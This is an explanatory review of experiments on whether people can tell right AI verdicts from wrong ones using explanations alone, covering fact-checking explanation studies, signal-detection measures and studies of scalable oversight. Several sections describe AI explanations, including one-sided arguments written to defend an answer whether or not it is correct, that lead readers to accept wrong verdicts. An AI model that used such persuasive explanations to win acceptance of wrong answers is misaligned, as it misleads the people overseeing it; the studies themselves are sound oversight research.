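# Whether people can verify an AI model's verdicts from its explanations alone

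## What is being tested when people judge a verdict from its explanation alone?

Language models can check a statement or an answer and return a verdict, such as true or false, usually with some reasons for it. Researchers in fact-checking, human–computer interaction and AI safety run experiments to test whether people can tell from those reasons alone if the verdict is right. Participants read the explanation and judge the verdict without opening the sources or searching the web.

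*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) contains a typical case. The claim is that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated it "half-true". The explanation is roughly that 1969 did bring the nation's largest well blowout, but two of the world's largest took place in the United States the year after, and experts agree that far smaller spills have been devastating. PolitiFact's journalists wrote this explanation, and Atanasova and colleagues trained models to build explanations by selecting sentences from the journalists' much longer reports. Annotators then saw the claim and a short explanation, but not the verdict, which they had to supply.

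A reader of the oil-spill explanation can see that it counts against the claim and can guess that the verdict is something short of "true". But the reader can't tell from the explanation whether those two blowouts really happened in 1970, because it would read the same if someone had invented them.

This matters because people have to supervise models on questions they cannot answer themselves. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, points out that the usual methods of alignment training rely on people judging outputs accurately, and that unreliable judgments risk rewarding answers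 that only look good. Everyday use also depends on oversight, often by one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

### Three abilities

An explanation might help a reader do three different things, and each calls for its own comparison.

- **Recovering the verdict.** The reader works out which label the model gave. The comparison is with the model's output, true or not, and researchers call this simulatability.
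- **Checking the verdict.** The reader works out which label is correct. The comparison is with the gold label, meaning the answer the experimenters treat as true.
- **Resisting a persuasive error.** The reader turns down a wrong verdict despite a good case for it. Only the wrong verdicts can show this.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) draw a similar division after sorting the measures in 32 earlier papers. They separate a person's understanding of what the model will predict, what the true label is, and where the model errs. They prove that an explanation derived from the model alone can help people predict the model, but that once people have seen the prediction, it cannot help them find the true label or spot an error unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

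Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding human language. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien learns that the model links this string to sports. The alien still can't tell whether the article is about sports, so its best policy is to follow the model. The proof assumes that the model's prediction already makes the best use of all the information the model has. Human readers of prose explanations are also rarely in the alien's position, since most can redo arithmetic or notice that a statement sounds odd. But if Chen and colleagues are right, any real checking has to come from that prior knowledge.

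People can respond well to correct arguments and still be poor at resisting incorrect ones. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, first unaided and then after three rounds with an AI adviser. In one arm of the study, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Judges who began with the wrong answer and met an adviser arguing for the right one switched to the right answer in 74.7% of sessions. Judges who began with the right answer and met an adviser arguing for the wrong one kept their answer in only 49.3%. These judges had more to go on than an explanation alone, because the advisers also cited sources and answered questions.

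### A reader who accepts everything

Suppose a model judges 100 claims and gets 80 right. A reader who goes through the explanations and accepts every verdict scores 80% accuracy and 100% agreement with the model, but has verified nothing. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanations would get the same scores. Correcting the agreement for chance, as the statistic Cohen's kappa does, would not reveal the problem, because the reader's labels are identical to the model's.

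Now take a careful reader who accepts 64 of the 80 right verdicts and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones. That also makes 80 correct decisions. Accuracy cannot tell these two people apart, so experimenters need measures that can:

- The **hit rate** is the share of right verdicts that the reader accepts.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of wrong verdicts that the reader accepts.
- **Discrimination**, in its simplest form, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.
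- The **acceptance rate** is the share of all verdicts that the reader accepts, right or wrong.

| | Accepts everything | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 80 right and 20 wrong verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate on those verdicts | 100% | 68% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 20% |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 60 points |
| Accuracy with 50 right and 50 wrong verdicts | 50% | 80% |

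The last row follows from a short formula. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of verdicts that are right. Then

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

When 80% of verdicts are right (p = 0.8), the rate of accepting right verdicts counts four times as much toward accuracy as the rate of rejecting wrong ones, so a reader who accepts everything scores 80%. At p = 0.5, the formula reduces to ½ + (H − F)/2, and accuracy depends only on discrimination, the difference between how often the reader accepts right verdicts (H) and wrong ones (F). Accepting everything, rejecting everything and tossing a coin then all give an expected score of 50%.

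Experimenters balance right and wrong verdicts mainly because, if the AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer do well and every kind of explanation seems to work. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) give this reason in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave each participant eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with the AI's answer right on four and wrong on four.

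Even with a balanced set, studies need to report results for right and wrong verdicts separately. A reader with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 70% scores 60% on a balanced set, and so does a reader with rates of 40% and 20%, although very different numbers of errors get past them. A similar problem arose in a study by Jain and colleagues, whose raters checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences with various kinds of help and could also search the web. Showing them an AI assistant's reasoning along with its verdict helped them most when the verdict was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not reliably change, so anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the reasoning had no effect.

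The 80-of-100 example is less artificial than it looks. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. One group saw only the AI's overall advice. Another also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% in the group with bare advice and 66.9% in the group with the fuller version, which looks like a modest success for explaining more. But the hit rate was 67.8% in the one and 77.4% in the other, while the false-alarm rate was 56.2% and 64.6%. Discrimination therefore went from 11.6 points to 12.8, hardly a change. Had half the advice been wrong and people behaved the same way, the gain of five points in accuracy would have shrunk to about half a point.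 And accepting everything would have scored 75%, better than either group. (Participants could see the car's photographs and data for themselves, so this was not a test of explanations alone.)

However, a balanced test uses a model that is wrong half the time, unlike the ones people actually use. In practice, the worry is often that people defer *because* they expect the model to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, kept the imbalance for this reason. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, let them converse with it, and arranged for its initial answer to be right on exactly three of every four questions. Participants improved from 55% correct on their own to 71% after the conversation, but they would have got 75% by always deferring to the initial answer. A study with a realistic error rate can be informative, provided it reports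 this comparison and analyses the wrong verdicts separately.

### Measuring discrimination

Acceptance rates alone show little about how accurately readers judge verdicts. A reader who accepts 80 of the 100 verdicts might have accepted the 80 right ones, for 100% accuracy, or might have accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 20 right ones, for 60%. As acceptance approaches 100%, the reader's accuracy approaches the model's own 80%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes this last point about AI advice in general.

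Studies use different terms, and some similar-sounding measures have different denominators. Much of the literature on AI advice, including *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. For the reader who accepts all 100 verdicts, false trust is 20% while the false-alarm rate is 100%. False trust depends on both the reader and how often the model is right.

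The simple difference between the two rates has a weakness of its own: it can change when a reader merely becomes more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) takes from Green and Swets's work of 1966, offers a way round this. Suppose each verdict, with its explanation, leaves the reader with some impression of soundness. Right verdicts leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader accepts whatever falls above a personal cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises hits and false alarms together. The measure d-prime is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations, and it stays put when the cutoff moves:

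d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The formula assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Equal rates give a d′ of zero, and the careful reader's rates of 80% and 20% give a d′ of about 1.7.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this framework to ten datasets about people taking AI advice on topics from skin cancer to deepfakes. They concluded that people do not discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect advice. They also found that people were often too stubborn, switching in only 34% of cases where the AI was right and they had first disagreed. Because people can accept too little advice as well as too much, Berger and colleagues separately estimate response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality.

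d′ can be misleading for a reader who accepts every verdict, because the formula breaks down when a rate is 0% or 100%. A common correction, used for instance in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total. With 80 right and 20 wrong verdicts, this reader's rates become 80.5/81 and 20.5/21, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. That is higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 implied by the rates in the used-car experiment, even though this reader has verified nothing. The distortion arises because the correction lowers the rate from the smaller set more. It disappears with 50 right and 50 wrong verdicts, which is a second, more technical argument for balance.

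### Hidden verdicts, shown verdicts and the baseline

In a hidden-verdict design, judges see the claim and the explanation and supply the label themselves, as Atanasova's annotators did. Experimenters can then compare that label with the model's verdict and with the gold label. On a true-or-false claim, the two comparisons agree when the model is right and disagree when it is wrong. A judge who always infers the model's verdict correctly from the explanation will therefore match the gold label as often as the model does, 80% of the time in the example above, without checking anything. Label leakage, where the wording gives the verdict away, makes the verdict easier to infer. In the oil-spill case, PolitiFact's ruling also served as the gold label and the explanations came from PolitiFact's own reports, so the exercise could measure how well an explanation conveys a correct ruling but not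 whether readers would catch a mistaken one.

In a shown-verdict design, judges see the verdict as well as the explanation and say whether the verdict is correct. Palod and colleagues used this design with high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow the explanations but probably not enough to solve the problems. Judges don't have to recover the verdict from the explanation, so the results bear directly on checking and resistance. When only two labels are possible, rejecting one means choosing the other, so judging the verdict amounts to finding the truth. With PolitiFact's six labels, though, a reader might be sure that "half-true" is wrong without knowing which label is right. Showing the verdict also means judges can be drawn toward the machine's answer, which worries Recchia and colleagues. That is probably an advantage in a study of how people use these systems, since users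 normally see the answer.

Both designs need a baseline without any explanation, because readers bring their own knowledge and guesses. In the baseline, readers see only the claim if the verdict is hidden, and the claim and the verdict if it is shown. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so they had about six points of discrimination without an explanation. An explanation is informative only to the extent that it improves on the baseline. Rahman and colleagues got their baseline by recording each judge's answer before the adviser began. Judges who heard a single adviser started at 61.4% accuracy and finished at 60.0%, so their final accuracy is not evidence that the adviser helped them sort truth from falsehood.

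## Can people find the right label when the verdict is hidden?

The oil-spill claim is one of the political statements that Atanasova and colleagues used to test whether readers could work out a hidden verdict. Later researchers borrowed their design. The models were very weak by current standards, so the scores are a poor guide to how well people would do with explanations from a 2026 model. But the experiment still shows what a hidden-verdict test measures and how its results can mislead.

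### The 2020 experiment

The claims came from LIAR-PLUS, a collection of 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had checked. PolitiFact's journalists wrote a report on each statement, which averaged about 900 words and ended with a justification of about 90 words. LIAR-PLUS omits every justification sentence containing a word identical or similar to the label, because naming the ruling would give the answer away.

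Annotators judged three kinds of explanation. The human-written ones were the journalists' justifications, minus the deleted sentences. For the extractive ones, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, picked four sentences from the report after training to match the journalists' justifications as closely as possible. For the jointly trained ones, a version of the model that also learned to predict PolitiFact's ruling picked the four sentences. This extra training might lead it to favour sentences that matter for the ruling.

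Both models selected sentences from a finished fact-check. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) calls this unrealistic, because such an article exists only after someone has verified the claim. It also means that the annotators were not really looking at a model's reasons for its own verdict. The jointly trained model did produce verdicts, but they were poor. Its macro F1, a score averaged over the six labels on which 1 is perfect, was 0.323. Atanasova and colleagues compared the annotators' labels with PolitiFact's ruling, not the model's prediction, so the test did not measure how well annotators could recover the model's verdict. An annotator could get the right label from the selected sentences even where the model had got it wrong.

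Each annotator labelled 80 explanations, and two annotators labelled each explanation. They chose between true and false, and also among PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" down to "pants on fire", or could answer that the explanation gave insufficient information. According to *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), the annotators were colleagues of the researchers with experience of fact-checking tasks, so they were probably better at the task than most people.

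The results for true and false were as follows. The percentages fit 77 human-written explanations and 80 of each of the other kinds.

| | Human-written | Jointly trained | Extractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators chose the correct label | 40.3% | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| Both chose the same wrong label | 6.4% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Both answered "insufficient information" | 6.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| The annotators disagreed | 46.8% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
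| Fleiss' kappa | 0.269 | 0.345 | 0.399 |

When both annotators chose the same label, it was usually correct (31 of 36 cases for the human-written explanations, 24 of 31 for the jointly trained ones and 19 of 28 for the extractive ones). But they chose the same label less than half the time, even when a professional journalist had written the explanation.

The table gives only a range for the average annotator's accuracy, because when two annotators disagree, at most one of them is correct. If "insufficient" counts as incorrect, the average annotator found the right label for 40% to 64% of the human-written explanations, 30% to 51% of the jointly trained ones, and 24% to 44% of the extractive ones.

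### Why agreement was highest on the least useful explanations

The last row of the table shows that annotators agreed most about the extractive explanations, even though these led them to the correct label least often. Annotators disagreed most about the human-written explanations, which surprised Atanasova and colleagues.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of judges agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often they use each answer:

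κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The annotators agreed 60% of the time on the extractive explanations. A kappa of 0.399 therefore implies a chance agreement of about 33%, the level expected if annotators used three answers about equally often. So "insufficient information" seems to have been counted as a third answer alongside "true" and "false", and to have made up roughly a third of the responses.

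This explains much of the odd result. Of the 60% agreement on extractive explanations, 25 points came from pairs who agreed that the text gave them too little to go on. If we count only the pairs who agreed on one of the two labels, the order reverses, with 47% agreement for human-written explanations, 39% for jointly trained and 35% for extractive. More people chose a label after reading the journalists' justifications, which gave them more chances to disagree about which label was right.

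Kappa can thus be high even if nobody can use the explanation. It can also be high when annotators make the same mistakes, since these count as agreement.

The "insufficient information" option is still a good idea. Without it, annotators would have had to guess, and some guesses would have counted as successes. But annotators could not check the explanation's facts, so those who chose a label were presumably reporting which label the explanation supported. The option therefore catches explanations that are vague or incomplete, but not ones that are clear and false.

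Deleting label words complicates matters further. PolitiFact gave a "half-true" rating to the claim that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. After the deletions, the journalists' justification contains only a question about how the politician Marco Rubio "fared" on his numbers, followed by the claim itself. It gives no reason for any ruling, probably because the reasons were in the deleted sentences. The jointly trained model did better here because it selected a sentence with the actual number of cancelled modifications, 699,924. In the oil-spill case, however, the justification still contains the phrases "not factually correct" and "makes no sense", which show the journalists' view about as plainly as a label would.

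### The trouble with six labels

Annotators did much worse with PolitiFact's full six-label scale. Both annotators chose the correct label for 20.8% of the human-written explanations, 16.3% of those from the jointly trained model and 13.8% of those from the extractive model. They disagreed on 67.5%, 57.5% and 51.3%, respectively. Atanasova and colleagues, who put these results in an appendix, report that the annotators struggled to tell the six labels apart.

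I̶t is easy to see why from another of their examples.

A politician claimed that Representative Gwen Moore was "Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress", having missed nearly 17% of House votes in one quarter of 2012. According to PolitiFact's justification, the figure is right but comes from Moore's worst quarter, and she was still the state delegation's most absent member over a longer period. PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly true", but a reader could defend "half-true" just as well, because the justification lists considerations for and against the claim without showing how much weight PolitiFact gives them. The difficulty may not be limited to human readers. A classifier trained on more than 10,000 claims with their human-written justifications reached a macro F1 of only 0.443.

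Reducing six labels to two creates another difficulty, because "half-true" has to be counted as either true or false. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, counted it as true, along with "mostly true". Under that rule, the correct answer for the oil-spill claim is "true", although nearly everything in the justification counts against the claim. A careful reader would probably answer "false" and be marked wrong. The 2020 paper does not state its rule, but any rule will make some sensible answers count as errors.

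### Rewriting the explanations

Sentences extracted from different places don't read smoothly together, and Jolly and colleagues wanted to fix that. Their program repeatedly inserts, deletes or reorders phrases and keeps a change if the result scores well enough on fluency, brevity and closeness to the original meaning. It then corrects the grammar, and a second model paraphrases the text.

The study also tested whether the rewritten explanations still conveyed the right label. It used 30 extracted and 30 rewritten explanations from each of two datasets, LIAR-PLUS and PubHealth (a set of health claims from eight fact-checking sources). For each dataset, two annotators answered "true", "false" or "insufficient" for every explanation.

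| Dataset | Annotator | Explanations | Correct | Wrong | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | 1 | Extracted | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 1 | Rewritten | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 2 | Extracted | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 2 | Rewritten | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| PubHealth | 1 | Extracted | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| PubHealth | 1 | Rewritten | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| PubHealth | 2 | Extracted | 21 | 9 | 0 |
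| PubHealth | 2 | Rewritten | 21 | 9 | 0 |

On LIAR-PLUS, the paper reports that the first annotator's accuracy was 80% with extracted sentences and 67% with rewritten ones, and the second annotator's was 44% and 56%. Atanasova's (2022) thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, includes the study but swaps the second annotator's figures. The thesis text is wrong, because both documents give the same counts for that annotator, 11 of 25 correct with extracted sentences (44%) and 13 of 23 with rewritten ones (56%). The second annotator therefore did slightly better with the rewritten versions.

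These percentages leave out every explanation that the annotator found insufficient. That choice is defensible, but it raises the scores of explanations that often leave readers without an answer. With rewritten text, the first annotator got 14 labels right, which is 67% of the 21 answers given but 47% of all 30 explanations. Atanasova and colleagues count all the explanations in the denominator, so their percentages are not comparable with these.

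The zeros for PubHealth also need care, because they may only reflect a label conversion. PubHealth has a label "unproven", and Jolly and colleagues converted "insufficient" into it. An annotator who meant "this explanation doesn't tell me enough" may therefore have been given credit for saying that the claim was unproven. Jolly and colleagues take the zeros to mean that both annotators found every explanation useful.

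### What such small samples can show

The two LIAR-PLUS annotators read the same 30 extracted explanations, and one found the correct label for 20 of them while the other found it for 11. That difference of nine is larger than the effect of rewriting on either person: one found six fewer correct labels and the other found two more. Two annotators are too few to tell whether rewriting helps or hurts. The uncertainty is large even for one person. The 95% confidence interval for 11 correct out of 25 is about 27% to 63%, and for 13 out of 23 it is about 37% to 74%.

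The 2020 experiment is somewhat larger, but its table supports fewer conclusions than it appears to. If the three kinds of explanation are treated as separate samples, the gap between human-written and extractive explanations in the top row is about 17 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 31, so the journalists' justifications probably were more informative. The evidence that joint training helped readers find the correct label is much weaker, because it rests on a difference of 24 explanations to 19. Differences between annotators may also be a confound. Labelling all the explanations twice, at 80 per annotator, would take about six people, and the paper doesn't report whether each of them saw all three kinds. If different pairs labelled different kinds, part of the difference between the columns could come from differences between annotators, which Jolly and colleagues found to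 be large.

Loakman and Lin repeated part of the 2020 study but left out the task with the hidden verdict, so a replication of that task would help. In their version, three doctoral students, who could see the verdict, ranked explanations by how well they covered the important points. The overall order was the same as in the 2020 study, with human-written explanations first, jointly trained second and extractive third.

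Neither study had a baseline condition in which people labelled the claim without an explanation, and adding annotators would not fix that. Two people choosing between two labels by coin toss would both be right 25% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators were with extractive explanations, though the comparison is a little unfair to the annotators, who could decline to answer. People usually do better than a coin toss. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, one group of judges was 61.4% accurate before hearing from an adviser. If two readers had that accuracy on political claims and made independent errors, both would be right 38% of the time from the claim alone, compared with 40.3% for the annotators who saw the journalists' justifications.

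The justifications may still have helped, since the annotators' unaided accuracy might have been much lower, particularly on obscure claims about state politics. But much of the score could also have come from what people already believed. Jolly and colleagues concluded that their explanations "help" with health claims, but they had no comparison to support this. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a crowd experiment that did include a claim-only condition.

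### Later versions of the test

Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, applied the design to social media, using explanations that summarised replies to a rumour. Two doctoral students each labelled 300 explanations from 50 conversation threads, choosing whether the explanation showed the rumour to be true, false or unverified, or was irrelevant. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an explanation was informative, and 88% of the time on the label.

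That is far more agreement than in 2020, and the instructions probably explain some of it. They told the students to answer "true" if the explanation included evidence for the claim *or* showed users believing it. A student following this rule would label a summary of credulous replies to a false rumour "true". The students were reporting which way each explanation leaned, and their agreement shows that they read the explanations the same way.

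Bilal and colleagues also used ChatGPT to judge which label each explanation suggested, then compared that label with the rumour model's own prediction. Summaries of the posts that mattered most to the model suggested its label in about 30% of cases and a different one in about 47%.

Current models usually write their own reasons, which can make the verdict very easy to recover. *READER* (2026) presents a system that detects AI-generated text and writes a rationale for each verdict. A simple classifier that saw only the rationale predicted the verdict with scores of about 0.98 or higher. Masking the label words made almost no difference, and the scores stayed that high when the verdict was wrong. If people can do the same, they would be about as accurate as the model in a hidden-verdict test with such rationales, and would mostly repeat its errors.

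Experiments that hide a current model's verdict from human readers are hard to find. In *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025), a language model rather than a person reads one justification supporting a claim and one refuting it, then picks one of PolitiFact's six labels without considering other evidence. Recent studies with people tend to show them the verdict. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) judged whether an AI's answers about science news were correct, and about 30% were not. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026) decided whether they could rely on an AI system's verdict about a claim.

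## Can people tell right verdicts from wrong ones when one system explains itself?

Of the experiments that show people the verdict, Palod and colleagues' is probably the closest to a pure test of explanations, because the participants mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Explanations seem to have helped them a little. In several other experiments, people mainly moved toward whatever verdict the explanation supported. The clearest exception is a set of logic questions that readers could work through themselves.

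### The exam-problem experiment

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered them. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each person saw eight problems, four that were the same for everyone and four drawn at random.

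Palod and colleagues assigned about 25 people to each of five groups:

- The **answer-only** group saw the problem and R1's answer.
- The **one-sided** group also saw an argument for the answer. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it under instructions to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.
- The **trace** group saw the full text that R1 generated before it answered.
- The **summary** group saw a version of that text which GPT-4o-mini had cut to under 250 words. Commercial chatbots usually show something similar.
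- The **two-sided** group saw reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, again from DeepSeek V3.

One problem is to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The trace uses a symmetry argument, checks that it applies, and then integrates by parts. In the two-sided version, the case against the answer lists slips that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate integral, but doesn't identify any in R1's solution. A reader who can't do the calculus might still notice that the objections are all hypothetical.

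The table gives the results. The hit rate is what Palod and colleagues call recall.

| | Answer only | One-sided | Summary | Trace | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (right answers accepted) | 60.4% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| False-alarm rate (wrong answers accepted) | 54.2% | 58.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| Discrimination (points) | 6 | 16 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| d′ | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
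| Acceptance rate | 57.3% | 66.0% | 58.5% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| False trust (accepted answers that were wrong) | 47.3% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different accuracies: 53.8% with the answer only, 58.3% with one-sided explanations, 56.2% with summaries, 60.4% with traces, and 60.4% with two-sided explanations. Judging by the percentages, these figures seem to leave out one person from four of the groups.

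The false-alarm rates also follow from the acceptance rate and false trust. Since half of the answers were wrong,

false-alarm rate = 2 × acceptance rate × false trust.

For traces, that is 2 × 0.645 × 0.419, or 54%.

### Did only the two-sided explanations help?

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

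People told right answers from wrong ones better in all four explanation groups than in the answer-only group, and they did so as well with traces as with two-sided explanations. Compared with the answer-only group, people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The paper's description of traces as pushing people to accept answers regardless of correctness fits this result poorly. It fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, because people who saw those accepted four points more of the wrong answers than the answer-only group did, though they also accepted 14 points more of the right ones.

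The two-sided and summary groups both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although Palod and colleagues present the two-sided group as the only one that did. The answer-only group also had the highest false trust, yet they claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust relative to that group. They acknowledge the answer-only group's result in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

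Traces and two-sided explanations differed mainly in how many answers people accepted. People who saw traces accepted 64.5%, and people who saw both sides accepted 57.3%. If the trace group had been strict enough to accept only 57.3%, then given their d′, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly the same as the two-sided group.

The two-sided explanations look slightly better on false trust because that measure favors stricter readers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, false trust equals F/(H + F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, when a reader becomes stricter but no more discerning, F falls proportionally faster than H, so false trust falls.

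Whether strictness is desirable depends on how often the model is right and how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer. If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the two kinds of explanation work equally well when the model is right about half the time, as it was here. If the model were right 80% of the time, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give 69% accuracy with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations, while accepting every answer would give 80%. If wrongly accepting an answer is much worse, two-sided explanations could still be the better choice.

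The samples are too small to settle much of this. If every judgment counts as independent, the 95% interval for discrimination is about 8 to 34 points with traces, 7 to 34 with two-sided explanations and −8 to 20 with the answer alone. Discrimination could be as much as 19 points higher or lower with traces than with two-sided explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that the two are equivalent. When all four kinds of explanation are pooled, their advantage over the answer alone is 12 points, but the interval still runs from −4 to 27.

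The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgments and half of all judgments concerned the same four problems. Only two of those four problems had wrong answers. If one wrong answer was unusually easy to catch from a particular explanation, that alone could change a group's false-alarm rate by several points.

Palod and colleagues also ran regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems. They found higher accuracy with two-sided explanations than with the bare answer (p = .032), and more acceptance of wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = .017). These were the only significant results in twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, and the paper mentions no correction for the number of tests. The raw difference in accuracy between the two-sided and answer-only groups is 7.3 points, with an interval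 from −2.6 to 17.0. Oddly, the regressions give tighter intervals than the raw counts, although allowing for such differences normally widens them when each person sees only one condition. The regression found no significant difference in accuracy between traces and two-sided explanations (p = .933).

### Problems that participants could not solve

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The problems they said they could not solve are the best test of whether people can verify an answer from its explanation alone, because participants had the least knowledge of their own to check it against.

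On those problems, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer only, 51.2% with one-sided explanations, 56.7% with two-sided ones, 57.0% with summaries and 58.9% with traces. Guessing would give about 50%. So the best explanations may have raised accuracy from about chance to a little above it, and traces did at least as well as two-sided explanations.

When participants said they knew the solution immediately, their accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone, higher than with any of the explanations. These subgroups are small, and the comparison doesn't show that explanations lower accuracy. But it fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people's ability to check a verdict comes from knowledge they already have.

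Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said it did for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces. The traces scored lower even though R1 wrote them while working towards its answer, whereas a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards.

The counts for traces can be reconstructed from the published percentages. Participants found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. They accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they found helpful, and 11 of the other 49. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a weak sign that the answer was right, yet participants who found it helpful usually accepted the answer even when it was wrong. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so the judgment may have influenced the rating. Someone who has just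 rejected an answer may not want to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

### News claims, with the system right or wrong

In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 200 people and claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in early 2025. In their system, ED2D, two teams played by GPT-4o debate a claim, drawing on Wikipedia, and a panel of model judges then gives a verdict. Participants saw the verdict, the whole debate and the retrieved passages, so they had more than an explanation and didn't have to choose between the two teams unaided.

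One hundred people judged claims on which ED2D was right, and another hundred judged claims on which it was wrong. Each hundred was split into four groups of 25, and each person judged ten true and ten false claims. They all knew that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how often they judged the claims correctly.

| What participants saw | False claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D wrong |
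|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6% | 59.6% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| ED2D's verdict and debate | 80.4% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 52.0% |
| Snopes's explanation | 85.6% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 82.8% |
| ED2D and Snopes | 88.0% | 68.0% | 92.4% | 75.6% |

On false claims, ED2D raised accuracy by 16.8 points when it was right and lowered it by 17.6 points when it was wrong. If the system is right on a share q of false claims, people gain on balance when q × 16.8 is greater than (1 − q) × 17.6. The break-even point is

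q = 17.6 / (16.8 + 17.6) = 51%.

On true claims, the gain was 13.8 points and the loss 16.8, which puts the break-even point at 55%. Both figures are rough. Each percentage is based on 250 judgments, so the intervals run from about 35% to 70%, even before accounting for repeated judgments by the same people.

ED2D was above both break-even points. It gave correct verdicts on 203 of 252 false claims (81%) and 146 of 196 true ones (74%). At those rates, showing people its output would raise their accuracy from about 63% to 73% on false claims and from about 68% to 74% on true ones. But people who adopted its verdict every time would score 81% on false claims and 74% on true ones.

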